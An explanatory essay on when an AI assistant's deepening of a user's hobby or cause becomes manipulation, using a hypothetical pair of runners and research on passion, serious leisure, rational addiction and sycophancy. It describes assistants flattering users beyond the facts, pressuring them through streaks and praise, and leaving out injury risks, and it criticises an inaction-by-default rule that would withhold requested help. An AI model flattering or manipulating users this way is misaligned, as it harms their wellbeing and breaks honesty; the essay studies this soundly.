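# When an AI assistant's deepening of a user's commitments counts as manipulation

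## What deepening a commitment means and why it is hard to judge

People use AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language, for help with hobbies, political causes, religious practice and careers. They often do so over many months, and their commitment to these pursuits may grow in that time. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, but some may come from the assistant, which answers questions at any hour, praises progress and suggests what to do next. This help can serve what the user cares about, but it can also be manipulation, meaning influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers still disagree about the exact definition.

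Suppose two users, Ruth and Colin, have never run before, and each asks an assistant for a beginner's running plan. A year later, both train every day and call themselves runners. Ruth's assistant offered her a choice of plans, gave reasons for each and explained when to rest. Colin's assistant praised every run, counted the days of his streak, raised his target each time he met it and told him little about injury. Someone who saw only their training logs probably could not tell them apart.

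Lee (2025) describes a real case similar to Ruth's in *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach*. He used ChatGPT to prepare for a half marathon in nine weeks. He was 25, had almost no endurance training and could at first run only about 2 km without stopping. When he reported a pinching feeling in his hip, ChatGPT suggested halving or slowing his fast intervals, and shortening that week's long run if the feeling got worse. When he asked why he should not train near his limit, it explained how easy running builds endurance and lowers the risk of injury. His weekly distance rose from under 10 km to more than 35 km, and he finished the race. This is one runner's account of himself, with no comparison, so the coaching may have contributed little to his gains. But it shows that a person's involvement can grow very fast even when an ordinary assistant gives options and reasons.

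Colin did not hear about the risk of injury, which is real. In *How much running is too much?*, Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025) followed 5,205 runners in an 18-month study, and 35 percent of them reported an injury. The rate of overuse injury was 1.64 times as high when a run was 10 to 30 percent longer than the runner's longest in the past 30 days, and 2.28 times as high when it was more than twice as long. Ever harder targets can lead to runs like these, and beginners have little margin for error. In *A Prospective Study on Time to Recovery in 254 Injured Novice Runners*, 254 of 933 novices got injured, and half of those injuries came within the first 119 km. Designers can allow for this risk. *Bloom* (2025), which describes an AI exercise coach, includes rules that the coach should recognise overexertion, recommend stopping where necessary and avoid validating unhealthy sources of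 motivation.

### Commitment, deepening and identification

A commitment is a lasting attachment to an activity, cause, belief or role that guides how a person spends time, money and attention. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) distinguishes it from desire and intention. Someone who wants to see a film hasn't yet decided to go, and someone who intends to see it will go unless a good reason not to comes up. A committed person persists despite some of those reasons. This persistence gets Ruth out of the door in the rain, but a stronger commitment can also be dangerous, because Colin may ignore a sore shin that would stop a casual jogger.

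Alonso also gives an example of an attitude hardening. Someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason will stop for almost anything. Then an annoying neighbour walks in, and the person keeps doodling to avoid him, even when their spouse suggests leaving. The only change is that the person has acquired a reason and acted on it. An assistant that supplies good reasons can therefore strengthen a commitment too, perhaps as much as one that supplies praise, so we cannot tell from the amount of strengthening which kind of assistant a person had.

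Deepening means making a person's existing commitment stronger, more demanding or more central to their life. A commitment is stronger when it would take more to make them stop. It is more demanding when they spend more time or money on it, or give up more for it. It is more central when they arrange more of their life around it. These changes don't always happen together. For example, a runner can spend more on shoes without caring more about running.

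Identification is how far a person defines themselves by an activity or cause. Golden, in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, quotes the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun on commitments that "give shape to a life, or define an identity". Colin is moving towards such a commitment when he says "I'm a runner" instead of "I run". Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort what people want into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A request for a running plan falls under practical goals, but a year later the change had reached the identity layer, which neither Ruth nor Colin had asked for.

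Deepening a commitment is easy to confuse with creating a desire or changing a belief. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained that advertising created desires, like a demon instilling a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware. Colin, however, was already interested in running. He may also come to run twice as much without changing his beliefs about running and health. When the commitment is itself to a belief, as in religion or politics, deepening it means holding the belief more firmly and building more of life on it, and the content of the belief can stay the same.

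A user can also become dependent on the assistant itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Colin need not be one of them, since he could delete the program tonight and still run tomorrow. But if his streak exists only in the chat, his commitment to running is harder to separate from dependence on the assistant, because leaving the assistant would mean losing the streak.

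### Why the usual complaints do not settle it

Someone who complains of manipulation can usually point to an unwanted intrusion, a lie or a later regret. Colin can't point to any of these. He wanted to run, he asked for the plan, and then he asked for the next one. Suppose too that everything the assistant told him was true, including that he had got faster and that his streak stood at 200 days. He is glad about all of it. He might even have wanted more, as Lee did. Lee found that ChatGPT encouraged him only when he wrote to it, which he often failed to do in his low weeks, and he recommended that future AI coaches add game-like features and displays of progress, which are close to the features that look suspicious in Colin's case.

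Still, these defences are weaker than they seem. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If so, Colin's request in month six for a harder target is poor evidence of what he wanted in month one. They add that each reply can be acceptable while the direction of the exchange is the problem. In their example, a person keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Every answer is kind and plausible, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider other explanations. They present this as a risk to investigate and do not claim to have observed it. Truthfulness has a similar weakness as a defence, because everything the assistant tells Colin about his progress over a year can be true and still leave out his shins.

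His gladness is hard to interpret too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant that used personal context changed people's decisions, but the researchers detected no matching change in how those people rated it. A good rating therefore does not show that an assistant left someone's choices alone. Colin's approval a year later raises a further problem, because the year of praise and targets helped shape the person giving it. Kanwal and Tran treat later approval as only one of several conditions that acceptable influence should meet.

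None of this makes deepening suspect in itself. Advice is supposed to change people, and Li and colleagues insist that anyone who alleges harm must name the bad outcome and then examine its connection to the use of AI. A sceptic could say that Colin just took up running and likes it, and the sceptic may be right.

### Why an assistant cannot stay neutral

An assistant cannot answer a user's question without affecting the user's enthusiasm. A running plan, for example, has to have some length, some tone and some view of what comes after week eight. If an assistant responds coolly to news of a first 10 km run, adds three warnings and never mentions a race, some beginners will lose interest. The response affects what they care about, just as praise would. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral".

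They write the idea down as a simple model:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b the person's beliefs, all at time t. The assistant's action is a, and m is how the product presents that action and asks for replies. The next values of x, θ and b depend on their present values, on a and m, and partly on chance. Most earlier work on aligning AI with human wishes treated θ as a fixed target outside the system, but in this model the assistant's behaviour can change it.

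Treating inaction as a safe default could leave users without help they asked for. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, that permits a course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences in the model. Inaction always passes this test, so in practice the rule would often recommend it, and a beginner who asked for a running plan might not get one.

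The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not make every kind of influence equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed subway car. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Similarly, Colin's assistant had to use some tone, but that alone does not excuse the one it used.

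### Approval, memory and sycophancy

The way developers build chat assistants gives some reason to expect the assistants to encourage users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it on example requests paired with good answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer. People sometimes like hearing that they are right, so this last stage can train the model to encourage them.

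Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) stress that agreement is often correct, and they count it as sycophantic only when the situation does not warrant it. Telling Ruth she has improved is accurate if she has, but telling Colin that running on a painful shin shows character would be sycophantic. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for users' well-being, argues that models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement when training rewards affirmation. An assistant can acknowledge that a missed day feels awful to Colin without agreeing that he must not miss one.

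It is still unclear how much human approval is to blame for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models and found that most of it was present before the stage that trains on human approval. But the behaviour matters more to a user than its origin, and it can also depend on what the assistant has stored about that user.

Memory, in a chat assistant, means that the program keeps notes about a user or records of past chats and gives them to the model with a new request. Personalisation means fitting replies to that user. Both can help a runner, since an assistant with a record of last month's hip pain can plan around it, but they can also bias the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The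 profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.97. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented and the messages were designed to tempt the models, so these figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often real users meet the problem. Still, a stored note such as "dedicated runner, 200-day streak" could easily come just before Colin's question about his shin.

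An assistant that isn't sycophantic could still deepen a user's commitment in a troubling way. For example, accurate praise that is given daily and tied to a streak is still a kind of pressure.

### The influence, the commitment and the outcome

Someone who asks whether Colin's assistant wronged him could be judging the influence, the resulting commitment or the outcome. The influence is what the assistant did, including the reasons it gave or withheld, the praise and the streak. The commitment is the attachment Colin has now. The question is whether it is really his, which depends partly on whether he would stand by it on reflection and could ease off if he chose. The outcome is how his life has gone, including his knees, sleep and friendships.

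These judgments often agree, but they don't have to. Colin may escape injury, make friends at a running club and come to love the sport for itself, so that a poor method has a good result. Ruth may follow sensible advice and get a stress fracture anyway. She may also become unable to bear missing a day, even if she was given only good reasons to run. *The Role of Perfectionism and Sport Commitment on Exercise Addiction* contrasts enthusiastic commitment, which rests on desire and resolve, with constrained commitment, which rests on a feeling of obligation to continue. A streak seems well suited to producing that feeling of obligation, but we can't tell from the chat log alone which kind of commitment a given runner ends up with.

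Evidence from long-term use would help here, but Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows people through sustained use of chatbots. They also found no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI.

Proposed standards tend to mix the three judgments. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, says a robot may influence people if it does so openly and in pursuit of goals that are really theirs, and if they know enough to refuse and are free to do so. Openness and freedom to refuse are features of the influence. Whether the goals are the user's own concerns the commitment, and whether the influence serves those goals largely concerns the outcome. Colin could see his streak counter and could have ignored it. But by the end of the year, one of the goals it served was keeping the streak going, which was not a goal he had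 when he asked for a beginner's plan.

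## How a pastime becomes part of a person's identity

Ruth and Colin went from asking for a beginner's plan to calling themselves runners. People made changes like this long before they had chat assistants, and sociologists and psychologists have studied how it happens among amateur astronomers, young swimmers and pupils in their first music class. Their work suggests which kinds of encouragement tend to go with an attachment that the person can control.

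### From dabbling to serious leisure

In *Citizen Science as Serious Leisure*, the sociologist Stebbins (2023) sorts free-time activities into three forms. Casual leisure gives immediate, short-lived pleasure and takes little or no training, like scanning the night sky with cheap binoculars. Project-based leisure is a one-off or occasional undertaking that takes planning and effort, such as climbing Kilimanjaro. Lee's half marathon would count as a project if he gave up running afterwards. Serious leisure is the systematic pursuit of a hobby, an amateur activity or volunteer work substantial enough to make a career in.

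Stebbins defines a career as a history of involvement, with turning points and stages of achievement, whether or not it earns money. A career is one of six qualities he uses to distinguish serious leisure from casual leisure. In serious leisure, people also have to persevere at times, and some of their good feelings about the activity come from getting through hard patches. They put in effort that draws on special knowledge, training or skill. They gain lasting benefits, such as a sense of accomplishment and belonging. They enter a social world with its own people, events and customs. Finally, they identify with the pursuit and say things like "I am an amateur botanist".

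Stebbins writes that identification rests on the other five qualities. On his account, Colin would come to call himself a runner because he has trained through a winter, learned to pace himself and got to know other runners, not just because someone told him he is one.

Stebbins also describes how a dabbler, such as someone who likes watching local birds, becomes a beginner in serious leisure. The person wants to know more and spend more time with the birds, so they start reading. Soon they look for others who share the interest, perhaps in a club or an evening class, and their commitment grows along with their competence. EBSCO's *Serious leisure*, a reference article, gives his names for the levels of involvement: neophyte, participant, moderate devotee, core devotee and, for those who earn money from the pursuit, devotee worker. It also lists the five typical stages of a leisure career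 as beginning, development, establishment, maintenance and decline.

*The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes a similar path for people learning a subject. In the first phase, triggered situational interest, something catches a person's attention, such as a friend's photos from a race. In the second, maintained situational interest, the attention lasts because the situation keeps supporting it, as a weekly training plan might. In the third, emerging individual interest, the person starts returning to the subject with less prompting, for example to find out why easy runs help. In the fourth, well-developed individual interest, the person keeps coming back for years and persists when the subject gets difficult.

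As people become more interested in an activity, they also learn more about it and value it more, according to *Exploring interest in education*, an article from OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute. Once Ruth understands why easy runs build endurance, she has more to be curious about and more reason to care about her next run. However, the model doesn't specify how long each phase lasts or what marks the start of the next, so we can't use it to say that a given user has moved too fast.

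In *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, Hidi and Renninger (2026) return to the model twenty years later. They stress that other people and the design of the environment help trigger interest, and that teachers and parents can support its growth. They add that fluctuations in interest are normal. Colin's streak counter can only record a normal dip as a broken streak.

### How often people stop

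Accounts like these can make the progress from beginner to expert look more regular than it is. Kuentzel and Heberlein (2006) point out in *From Novice to Expert* that research on how people specialise in a pastime had relied entirely on surveys taken at a single time. Such surveys can compare beginners with experts, but they can't show how many beginners will become experts. In *Social Status, Self-Development, and the Process of Sailing Specialization*, Kuentzel and Heberlein also discuss the argument that sailors want different things from sailing depending on whether they came to it through yacht clubs, sailing schools or boat shows.

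*On the Development of Harmonious and Obsessive Passion* (Mageau, Vallerand and colleagues, 2009) followed 196 Montreal pupils who had never played an instrument through their first five months of music classes. By the end, only 36 percent had developed even a moderate passion for playing, meaning that they loved it, valued it and gave it time. Average practice fell from 90 minutes a week in the middle of the term to 62 minutes near its end, and more than a third of the pupils were not practising at all by the middle. *Obsessive Passion* (Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues, 2015) describes the class as mandatory, so people who choose an activity for themselves, as Ruth and Colin did, may well stick with it more often.

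Mageau and colleagues also studied children with almost four years' experience of an activity, and musicians and athletes with almost ten. They found that 92 percent of the children and all of the musicians and athletes were passionate about their activity. The difference suggests that passion grows steadily with experience, but the researchers note that it could also come from people without a passion dropping out along the way. If dropping out explains most of the difference, a user who still asks about running after a year was probably keen to begin with, and the assistant may deserve less of the credit or blame.

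People also leave serious pursuits. The reasons Stebbins mentions include the demands of work and family, arthritis that stops someone from hunting for mushrooms, and a feeling of having got all they can from the activity. He thinks amateur scientists rarely leave just because they lose interest. This is compatible with the music figures, since pupils who lose interest in the first few months never become amateurs.

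### Two ways an activity enters identity

*Les Passions de l'Âme* (Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues, 2003) defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important and put time and energy into. All of these criteria have to be met, so someone who enjoys crosswords and does one every day, but wouldn't much mind if they disappeared, has no passion for them. Vallerand and colleagues argue that a passion becomes part of who a person is.

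The dualistic model of passion distinguishes two kinds by how the activity became part of the person's identity. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Harmonious passion develops when someone freely accepts an activity as important, with no conditions attached. The person strongly wants to do it but can leave it for another day, and it fits in with the rest of life. Obsessive passion develops when the activity becomes part of the person's identity under pressure. The pressure may come from other people or from within, for example because the person's self-esteem or acceptance by others has come to depend on the activity, or because they can no longer control their excitement about it. They still like the activity but feel they have to do it.

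To measure the two kinds of passion, Vallerand and colleagues asked 539 college students to think of an activity that was very dear to them. The students named more than 150 activities, most often dance, hockey and skiing, and had been doing them for almost six years on average. They rated 34 statements about their activity from 1 to 7, and the researchers kept the 14 that best separated the two passions. The harmonious statements include "This activity is in harmony with the other activities in my life" and "For me it is a passion, that I still manage to control". The obsessive statements include "I have a tough time controlling my need to do this activity" and "My mood depends on me being able to do this activity".

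Students who scored higher on either harmonious or obsessive passion were more likely to value the activity and to call it a passion, but obsessive passion was more strongly linked to identity. Students showed how much the activity was part of their identity by choosing from seven drawings of two circles, one for themselves and one for the activity, that overlapped to different degrees. After the researchers controlled for the other kind of passion, the overlap had a correlation of .49 with obsessive passion and .16 with harmonious passion. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the scale. A person who agrees with the obsessive statement "I have difficulty imagining my life without this activity" has already said something close to what the circles measure.

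Harmonious and obsessive passions are hard to tell apart by counting hours. In all three of their studies, Mageau and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups practised. A difference may appear when conditions turn bad. Vallerand and colleagues surveyed 59 recreational cyclists in August and asked them in February whether they were still riding through the Quebec winter. *The roles of autonomy support and harmonious and obsessive passions* (Bonneville-Roussy, Vallerand and Bouffard, 2013) reports that those with an obsessive passion were more likely to be still riding. If Ruth and Colin both got shin splints, their training logs might differ in the same way.

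### What went with each kind of passion

The people around a beginner may affect which kind of passion develops, if the kind depends on how the activity enters the person's identity. Mageau and colleagues tested this by measuring autonomy support, or encouragement that offers choices, gives reasons and acknowledges the other person's feelings. A controlling adult instead presses a child to think, feel or behave in a particular way. The researchers expected autonomy support to go with harmonious passion and pressure with obsessive passion.

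Their first study covered 229 experts with an average age of about 20: 84 musicians, 116 swimmers and 29 skiers. They practised for about 21 hours a week. The researchers assigned each person to the harmonious or the obsessive group by which of the two scores was higher relative to the rest of the sample. The harmonious group reported more autonomy support from their parents and coaches or teachers, averaging 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 5.28 for the obsessive group. The obsessive group identified more strongly with the activity, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the researchers tested it by itself.

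People who feel pressured may describe their parents as more controlling than they are, so in the second study the researchers asked the parents directly. The children were 163 six- to sixteen-year-olds at summer camps for science, dance or nature. The harmonious group again had more supportive parents. The clearest difference in the study was that parents of children in the obsessive group more strongly wanted their child to focus on one activity and put others aside. The children's own wish to specialise differed in the same direction, but only weakly. The researchers did not measure identification because some of the children were too young to understand the questions.

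The third study followed the 196 music pupils through a term. In the first or second class, they answered questions about whether playing could become part of who they were and whether they liked to specialise. Two months later they described the adults around them, and at the end of the term they completed the passion scale. By then 70 had become passionate, 40 harmoniously and 30 obsessively. Compared with the rest, these 70 had identified more with playing from the start, and their parents had valued music more. Compared with the obsessive pupils, the harmonious ones had received more autonomy support and had parents who valued music less.

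The table gives the kind of passion that went with a higher score on each measure.

| Measure | Study 1: experts | Study 2: children at camps | Study 3: new music pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | Harmonious | Harmonious | Harmonious, and passion in general |
| Identification with the activity | Obsessive (weakly) | No measure | Passion in general |
| Own preference for specialising | No measure | Obsessive (weakly) | Passion in general |
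| Parents' preference for specialising | No measure | Obsessive | Passion in general |
| Parents' valuing of the activity | No measure | No measure | Obsessive, and passion in general |

Only autonomy support distinguished the two passions in every study. The findings on identification were less consistent. In the third study, identification came before passion and was associated with both kinds: pupils who could picture themselves as musicians at the start were more likely to have a passion for music five months later. This complicates Stebbins's order, in which identification follows from effort, skill and company. A person may need some idea of becoming a runner to put in the effort, and that effort may then make them a runner.

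Mageau and colleagues suggest that identification becomes risky only later, when the activity takes up too much of a person's identity. They also suggest that a push to specialise may help a beginner but may feel, to someone further along, like pressure to give up other things they love. If they are right, the same encouragement from an assistant could do Colin good in month one but not in month twelve. But these suggestions rest on comparisons between different children doing different activities, and nobody in these studies went from one stage to the next.

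### How strong the evidence is

The differences between the harmonious and obsessive groups were small. For each study, the researchers looked for the weighted combination of measures that best told the groups apart. A number called the canonical correlation shows how well this combination worked, from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Its square is the share of the variation in the combined score that comes from differences between the groups:

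0.24² ≈ 0.06

In the first study, autonomy support and identification together accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in group membership. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing an expert's group from them would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The correlation was .37 (about 14 percent) for the children at camps and .24 again for the music pupils. The measures did much better at separating passionate music pupils from the others (.55, or about 30 percent). It seems easier to predict whether someone will become passionate than which kind of passion they will have.

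The two groups also had a lot in common. Among the experts, the "obsessive" group scored higher on the harmonious statements (5.37) than on the obsessive ones (5.03). When the researchers split each scale at its middle score, 79 of the 229 experts were in the upper half on both scales, and 77 were in the upper half on just one. An obsessive passion in this research is therefore often a harmonious passion with a stronger feeling of compulsion added. But this doesn't hold for everyone in the three studies. Children at the camps had low obsessive scores in both groups, and so did the harmonious music pupils.

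Very few of the adults seem to have been harsh. Parents of the obsessive children at the camps averaged 2.91 out of 7, below the middle of the scale, on wanting their child to specialise, and both groups of experts described their parents and coaches as fairly supportive. Because the studies compare supportive adults with slightly less supportive ones, they provide little evidence about the effects of heavy pressure.

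All three studies are correlational, as Mageau and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't show that autonomy support causes harmonious passion. The influence could run the other way. Parents may relax with a child who plays happily and still does her homework, and step in when a child plays all evening and fails at school. The third study provides slightly stronger evidence because the pupils described the adults around them three months before they completed the passion scale. But the pupils had already taken two months of classes when they described the adults, which is enough time for parents to react to how a child was taking to the instrument.

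Bonneville-Roussy and colleagues later studied more advanced music students. Among 144 students at summer academies, autonomy support from their main teacher had a small correlation with harmonious passion (.19) and no significant correlation with obsessive passion (.10). A second study followed college music students over time. According to Lalande and colleagues, it found that autonomy support predicted harmonious passion, while teachers' controlling behaviour predicted obsessive passion.

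This suggests that support and control are not simply two ends of one scale. Bonneville-Roussy and colleagues point out that teachers often do both, for example by offering students choices while also pressuring them. Colin's assistant could likewise let him choose between three training plans and then remind him each evening that his streak is in danger. We would have to look at the pressure as well as the choices to judge the assistant's behavior.

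### Unmet needs in the rest of life

People who get the same encouragement can also come to depend on an activity to different degrees, because the rest of their lives differ. Lalande and colleagues proposed that people who lack autonomy, competence or connection elsewhere may cling to an activity that provides them. If Colin feels useless at work and sees few friends, running may be the one part of the day when he feels good at something. Ruth, who meets these needs elsewhere, might enjoy running just as much but lose less when she misses a run.

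The researchers tested this in four studies with 648 people in total. The first covered musicians with jobs, the third young basketball players, and the fourth Quebec government professionals who were passionate about their work. In these three, people whose needs were met by the activity itself scored higher on both kinds of passion, while people whose needs were unmet outside it scored higher only on obsessive passion. The fourth study is the most informative of the three because the researchers measured passion twice. Workers whose needs were less satisfied in their lives overall had higher obsessive passion six months later than their first scores would predict. Still, the workers' obsessive passion scores averaged below 2 out of 7, so few of them can have been obsessive in the everyday sense.

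In a small experiment in the second study, the researchers asked some people to write about a recent event outside their favourite activity in which they had felt competent, connected or free to choose, and others about one in which they had not. People who recalled the bad event scored higher on obsessive passion (3.50 versus 2.96), but the groups did not differ in harmonious passion. This is better evidence of cause than a survey can give, but the result was barely significant (p = .049). A few minutes of writing may also only have changed how people felt about their hobby that day, so the experiment doesn't show that years of loneliness turn a healthy hobby into a compulsion.

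The survey results also need careful interpretation. Among the musicians and the basketball players, unmet needs elsewhere had almost no direct correlation with obsessive passion (−.13 and −.11). The link appeared only when the researchers compared people who got equal satisfaction from the activity itself. The link may be real, since people who are satisfied in one part of life tend to be satisfied in others, which can hide it. But such adjustments can also create misleading results, and Lalande and colleagues list this as a limitation.

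### From parents and coaches to an assistant

These studies didn't involve AI assistants, and a chat assistant doesn't have a parent's or coach's power. A parent can sell the violin, pay for the camp or show disappointment, and a coach can leave a swimmer off the team. Children can't easily replace either of them, but Colin can close the app, ignore a target or ask a different assistant. Most of the people in Mageau and colleagues' research were between about 10 and 22, and adults who take up a hobby may be less easily swayed.

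This difference also affects what counts as autonomy support. Mageau and colleagues measured it by asking music pupils whether they felt free to organise their own practice or felt forced to practise at set times. Almost any assistant would do well on that measure, because it cannot make anyone practise. It would be better to ask whether the assistant gives reasons, takes a user's reluctance seriously and stays warm whatever the results. Ruth's assistant explained when to rest, which is the kind of reason-giving the researchers had in mind.

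An assistant may still be able to reproduce some of the pressure. Mageau and colleagues think that controlling adults foster obsessive passion in children by teaching them that approval depends on taking part or doing well. An assistant that praises Colin warmly when he meets his target and responds flatly when he misses it follows the same pattern. It is unclear how much he cares about its approval. Few adults need a chatbot's approval as a child needs a parent's, though the small share of users who seem emotionally attached to ChatGPT may be more vulnerable. Colin could also adopt the standard himself and come to feel worthless on days without a run, even if nobody else disapproves.

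The description of the two passions is easier to apply to interests developed with an AI assistant than the findings about what causes them. The scale can be used whether a person's interest grew with the help of a father, a coach or a chatbot, and researchers have already used it for activities from basketball to paid work. If Ruth and Colin both filled it in, we could learn something about the kind of commitment each now has, but not whether the assistant produced it.

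Unmet needs are harder for an assistant to take into account because it usually knows only what the user types. A friend might notice that Colin has stopped coming to dinner, while his assistant would have to ask or wait for him to mention it. Lalande and colleagues suggest that friends and family of someone with an obsessive passion could encourage other activities, so that the person has more than one way to feel capable and connected. An assistant can make the same suggestion, and tell a beginner where the local running club meets.

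## Why people who have invested in something tend to invest more

Ruth and Colin each ran a little more every month for a year. They may have gained better reasons to run, because running gets easier and more interesting as a person gets fitter and learns more. Or they may have felt committed by the running they had already done, and would have carried on even if their reasons had got worse. Both explanations predict the same rising curve in a training log, but the difference matters a great deal when judging an assistant. An assistant that helps Ruth become a better runner is serving her, but one that helps Colin feel he has gone too far to stop probably isn't serving him.

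### Practice as a kind of capital

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, explain the rise without any change in what people want. They start from a remark by Alfred Marshall, an earlier economist, that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. On their account, the man's taste stays the same and his skill as a listener grows. They call this skill consumption capital, meaning knowledge and experience from past consumption that let a person get more out of each hour. In symbols:

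M = f(t, S), with ∂²M/∂t∂S > 0

Here M is the appreciation a person gets from music, t is the time they spend on it and S is their stock of music capital. The inequality means that an extra hour yields more appreciation when S is larger. Past appreciation adds to S, so an experienced listener needs less time to get the same appreciation, and people usually take more of something when it becomes easier to get. Running may work the same way. Half an hour left Ruth gasping in her first week, but a year later she can run round the park in that time with enough breath to talk to a friend.

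Ruth still may not spend more hours running. Each hour now gives her more, so she could enjoy running more than before in less time. Stigler and Becker show that the hours tend to rise only if demand is elastic, meaning that people want much more of the experience when it takes less time to get.

They also describe a harmful version, in which past consumption reduces the capital. In their example, each use of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a person may take more while getting less euphoria. If Colin runs to calm down after work and needs a longer run each month to get the same relief, his hours will rise as Ruth's do, but for nearly the opposite reason. It would therefore help to know whether he gets more or less out of an hour of running than he used to.

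### The model of rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed this idea into a model of how consumption changes over time. Their examples of things that are addictive to some people include jogging and religion as well as liquor and cigarettes. They call a person potentially addicted to an activity if doing more of it now leads them to do more of it later. A person's satisfaction at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is current consumption of the addictive good, y is everything else and S is the stock left by past consumption. In the simplest case, the stock grows with consumption and fades at a rate δ:

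dS/dt = c − δS

The central condition is that past consumption raises the marginal value of present consumption, which is the value of having one more unit now:

∂²u/∂c∂S > 0

Suppose that half of Colin's stock, S, fades each month and that he starts with none. The net value to him of one more hour of running is 4 + βS − c, where c is the number of hours he has already run that month and β is the strength of the pull from past running. He stops when this value reaches zero, so he runs c = 4 + βS hours. The table shows his hours for three values of β.

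| β | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Stays at 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 5.75 | 6.3 | Levels off at 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Rises by 2 a month without limit |

The formula for what the runner values stays the same throughout, and only his stock of past running changes. If past running moderately increases how much he runs now, his running doubles and then levels off. If the effect is twice as strong, his running keeps increasing. Time and injuries limit real runners, but the example shows why two people with fairly similar habits in month two can run very different amounts by the end of the year.

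In this example Colin thinks only about the current month. The person in Becker and Murphy's model looks ahead, and then the central condition is necessary but not sufficient. Near a steady level of consumption, past consumption raises present consumption only if

(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

α_cS measures the pull of past consumption, like β above. α_SS is negative, and its size measures how quickly the benefits of a bigger stock shrink or its harms grow. σ measures how heavily the person discounts the future. With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and α_cS = 0.25, the left side is 0.275. A runner who looks ahead will then run more as the stock grows if −α_SS is 0.2, but will cut back if it is 0.4, perhaps because strain on the knees builds up fast. People who care little about the future are more likely to meet the condition, which fits the common view that impatience makes harmful addictions more likely.

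Becker and Murphy add that a temporary event can have a lasting effect. Someone who drinks heavily during a stressful period may build up a large enough stock of past consumption to keep drinking after the stress ends. Lalande and colleagues similarly suggest that people cling to an activity when the rest of life goes badly, but Becker and Murphy attribute the later drinking to the stock rather than to the person's continuing needs.

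### Objections to the capital explanation

One objection, made in a Mises Daily article, is that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, because they relabel everything we would normally call a change in taste as a change in consumption capital. This is a serious problem if nobody can measure the capital separately. Stigler and Becker defend the relabelling on the grounds that it produces new predictions, such as the one about elastic demand. But a theory can predict behaviour well and still be a poor description of what happened to someone. If Colin used to want to see his friends in the evening and now wants to run, saying that his underlying tastes are the same does little to describe that change.

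Another objection is that the model leaves little room for regret, because it treats a person's present and future behaviour as one consistent plan. Becker and Murphy contrast this with theories, such as Thomas Schelling's, in which different sides of a personality compete for control, and one side joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. Such struggles are common, and a consistent plan doesn't easily account for them. Critics also complained that the model portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still without the drug. This answers the complaint about happiness, but it doesn't explain why some people want help to stop.

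If people plan ahead, news that cigarettes will cost more next year should make them smoke less today. Loewenstein and Rick report in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* that some studies have confirmed this prediction, but that later research has challenged some of the model's assumptions and predictions.

People may also find out what they like by trying it. *Demand*, a chapter on the economics of culture, mentions this theory, called learning by consuming, alongside consumption capital. On this view, Ruth may always have been the sort of person who loves running, and she learned this from her year of training. The theory also explains why so many beginners give up. They find out that they don't like the activity.

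Even if tastes are stable, so that an assistant can't change what a user fundamentally wants, it could still be to blame. Stigler and Becker say that advertising works by changing what people believe they will get from a product, "correctly or incorrectly". Colin's assistant could likewise raise his demand for running by leaving him with a false idea of the risks.

### Side bets

In *Notes on the Concept of Commitment*, the sociologist Howard Becker (1960) argued that past steps can bind people. They become committed when they make a side bet, which ties some outside interest to staying on a consistent course. He gave the example of a house buyer who refuses to go above $16,000 and proves to the seller that he has bet someone else $5,000 that he won't. The bet has nothing to do with the value of the house, but the buyer would lose $5,000 if he raised his offer.

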